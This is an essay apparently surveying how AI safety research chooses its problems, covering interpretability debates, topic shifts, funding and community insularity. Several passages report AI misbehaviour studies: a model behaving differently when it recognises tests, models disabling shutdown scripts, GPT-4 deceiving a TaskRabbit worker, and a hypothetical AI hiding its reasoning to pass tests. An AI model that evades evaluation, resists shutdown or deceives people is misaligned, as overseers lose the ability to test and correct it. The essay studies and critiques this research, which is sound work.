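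It also drew on an Anthropic experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the prompt comparison.

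Nanda used this case in a talk to argue for proxy tasks, but Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end and not especially helpful along the way. His team usually investigates an interesting behaviour freely until it understands what is going on. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using simple methods and a final test, but much weaker evidence for using a task to guide the research from the start.

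The new rule affects which problems the team studies. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important. But it doesn't know what these models will look like, so it thinks researchers can't study the problem productively yet. A newcomer who looked only at the team's projects might wrongly conclude that the team considers the problem unimportant.

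### Objections to the new standard

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment that people who plan research around its expected benefits will miss important discoveries. Newton couldn't have predicted what mechanics would be used for before he invented it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental steps, and that such steps could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

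Ngo didn't think researchers had to understand intelligence completely to prevent everyone from dying. But he couldn't tell whether much of the incremental work helped or did harm, and he didn't want to rely on luck. Shah accepted that any piece of incremental work might backfire, but thought that such work substantially reduced risk on average. People who agree with Ngo have a reason to protect slow, fundamental research even if it produces few results for years.

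In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind researchers concede that strict time limits might prevent breakthroughs. They disagree among themselves about how much of the field should follow its curiosity. They aim their recommendation at the next researcher, because they expect too many people to choose curiosity-driven work just because they enjoy it. But they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, so they rely on an impression of how researchers currently divide their time.

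Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares it to using a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer inspect a program as it runs. The programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once, including some she didn't know she was making. Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on a new kind of AI.

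He thinks the ambitious work is progressing. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

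A commenter doubted that anyone could understand a whole AI system, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter also found it hard to see how this differs from pragmatic interpretability if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably. Another reader replied with a worst case in which an AI encrypts its thoughts and passes every test of its behaviour.

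Much of the argument is about how to evaluate methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods take more effort to use than methods that look only at a model's outputs, yet pragmatic researchers compare both on the same tasks. Researchers will keep the methods that win these comparisons, even if others taught them more. Gao's preferred measures also have a drawback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones, and researchers have little incentive to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than an old one.

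A proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This avoids part of the problem, but somebody still has to decide which kinds of understanding to test. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later in December 2025, concluded that the pragmatic and ambitious approaches each get something important right and miss something.

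Academics have reached a standard similar to Nanda's. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether its findings help people make concrete decisions outside the field. Others think critics of interpretability overlook what the field has already done. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 devised a way to explain image classifiers and used it to find one of the best classifiers of the time.

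### How far did the topics shift?

The July 2026 genealogy records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, papers, grants and laws. "Foundations and strategy", a category that includes philosophical work on global risks and mathematical work on idealised agents, fell from 67% of these events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%.

Foundational events fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026, but their number barely changed. They made up six of the nine events in the first period and about five of the 82 in the last, excluding funding. The first period lasted nine years and the last only two and a half, so foundational events were recorded more often per year in the last one. Their share fell because the other categories grew so much.

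The genealogy also comes with a warning that its counts reflect what its compiler collected, which may differ from what happened. The compiler used much more detailed sources for recent years. Up to 2012, the table lists only the founding of organisations, not the papers their staff wrote. An experiment from 2025 was therefore much more likely to be included than a 2008 essay on decision theory, so the counts could exaggerate the shift.

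Some shift did happen, though. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for philosophical work on these risks, closed in 2024, the same year MIRI gave up technical research as its main activity. We can't tell from the genealogy how large the shift was or what caused it, and its compiler describes the explanations in it as interpretation.

### Other explanations

The rise of language models explains the timing better than heuristics do. Researchers had predicted for years that AI systems might behave differently during tests, but according to Nanda's team, only minor signs of this appeared before 2025. Even researchers who valued quick results could not have run the Sonnet 4.5 experiment in 2015.

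Funding may explain the growth of some topics better than others. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the growth in papers, so money may have drawn people to the subject. For evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, the genealogy lists no specific grants before 2024 and about $96.7 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. But ARC Evals, one of the main evaluation organisations, started in 2022 and must have had funding, so the grant records are incomplete.

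David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to study the most advanced models. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics, but the belief could still steer people towards company jobs and the problems that companies want solved.

Employers can also influence which topics researchers work on by controlling what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This could make a problem look neglected even when many researchers inside the company take it seriously. Nanda's team says it has a lot of autonomy and didn't change direction to prove itself useful to Google.

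Interpretability researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI saw the same improvements in models. Nanda's team at DeepMind began judging its work by proxy tasks, while Gao and some of his colleagues at OpenAI continued to pursue full understanding. Working at a company with advanced models therefore doesn't dictate which problems a researcher chooses. But people may join teams whose approach they already like, so this rough comparison can't isolate the effect of a heuristic.

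An experiment could test more directly whether heuristics change which problems researchers consider important. They would all read the same 20 problems. Half the researchers, chosen at random, would then spend an afternoon looking for counterexamples to proposed solutions, and the other half would spend it designing experiments they could finish in a day. Afterward, everyone would rank the problems by importance. Funding, jobs and models would be the same for both groups on average, so a difference between their rankings would come from the heuristics.

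### Does a closed community narrow its problems?

Heuristics have more influence when the people who choose projects, fund them and judge the results all learned the same ones. Transformer argues that AI safety risks this because funders and researchers live and work close together, often know one another socially, and depend heavily on a few donors with ties to effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues had also described recruitment and research as reinforcing each other. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

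The connections are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they narrowed the field's range of problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one possible kind of separation by looking at who wrote papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into safety, ethics (research on matters such as bias, fairness and accountability) or both.

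They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two communities. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers it was 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a collaboration between the communities counts once in the overall figure and once in each community's own. For every such collaboration, the two percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

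(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This calculation works only if every author belongs to one community or the other. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had done both kinds of work, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to a side. The separation between specialists is real, since pairing the authors who did only one kind of work at random would put about half of collaborations within a community, rather than 83.1%. But the 83.1% figure doesn't describe the whole field, because so many researchers have done both kinds of work.

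Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connections between the safety and ethics communities depend on very few people is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the community labels at random. Most co-authorship networks have a few very well-connected members, so the claim would be nearly as true if safety and ethics weren't separate at all.

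The study covers conference papers, while much alignment research appears first on forums or as preprints. It also misses people who use one another's work without coauthoring papers. Still, it suggests that many safety specialists rarely work with people who would bring them different problems. Roytburg and Miller describe a heuristic that may help keep the two sides apart. Engineers tend to prefer problems they can state precisely enough to build into a model, and a demand for justice is hard to state that precisely.

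### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines how a close-knit community might misjudge a problem. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive examples but didn't work out how often such combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. When Terrace analysed the sessions systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

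Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated descriptions. In one story, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and the models did, which may show only that they follow instructions.

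One suggested test is to check whether a frightening story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. For example, a model that receives conflicting instructions about finishing a task and shutting down may sometimes avoid shutdown. Researchers could give it equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it responds just as inconsistently, the shutdown result may be a sign of confusion.

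Some of this disagreement comes from different standards of evidence. A breaker needs only one plausible failure, and one of the deception studies likewise called its single example an "existence proof". That standard is reasonable for deciding whether something can happen, but Summerfield and colleagues mostly want to know how often models do it without encouragement, which requires counts and comparisons. Readers who learned the breaker's standard may treat a single striking transcript as a more serious finding than it is.

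They also point out that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers, and that its members already expected very powerful AI soon. They warn of "groupthink" but don't count the authors or compare their conclusions with those of outsiders. They stress that they want better methods because they take scheming and the possibility that AI threatens human survival seriously.

People inside the community have sometimes made the same kind of correction. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. Confusion doesn't explain every case, because some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after a similar clarification.

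### The case for staying close

Close communities can work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science has other problems, including reviewers who hand the work to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he already knows is much easier because he would have to vet a stranger first. Hiring acquaintances saves time but favours people who have learned the same habits.

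Outsiders also ignored these problems for years. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. If early alignment researchers had needed those academics' approval, many would probably have worked on something else. A closed community can therefore keep working on a problem that other scientists would have dropped, even if it overlooks other problems.

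This defence is weaker now that universities take the subject seriously. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Krueger reported in 2023 that one reason safety researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The need for speed doesn't justify limiting discussion to colleagues, because researchers can post a result on a forum today and next week ask someone who has never used the forum to look for mistakes.
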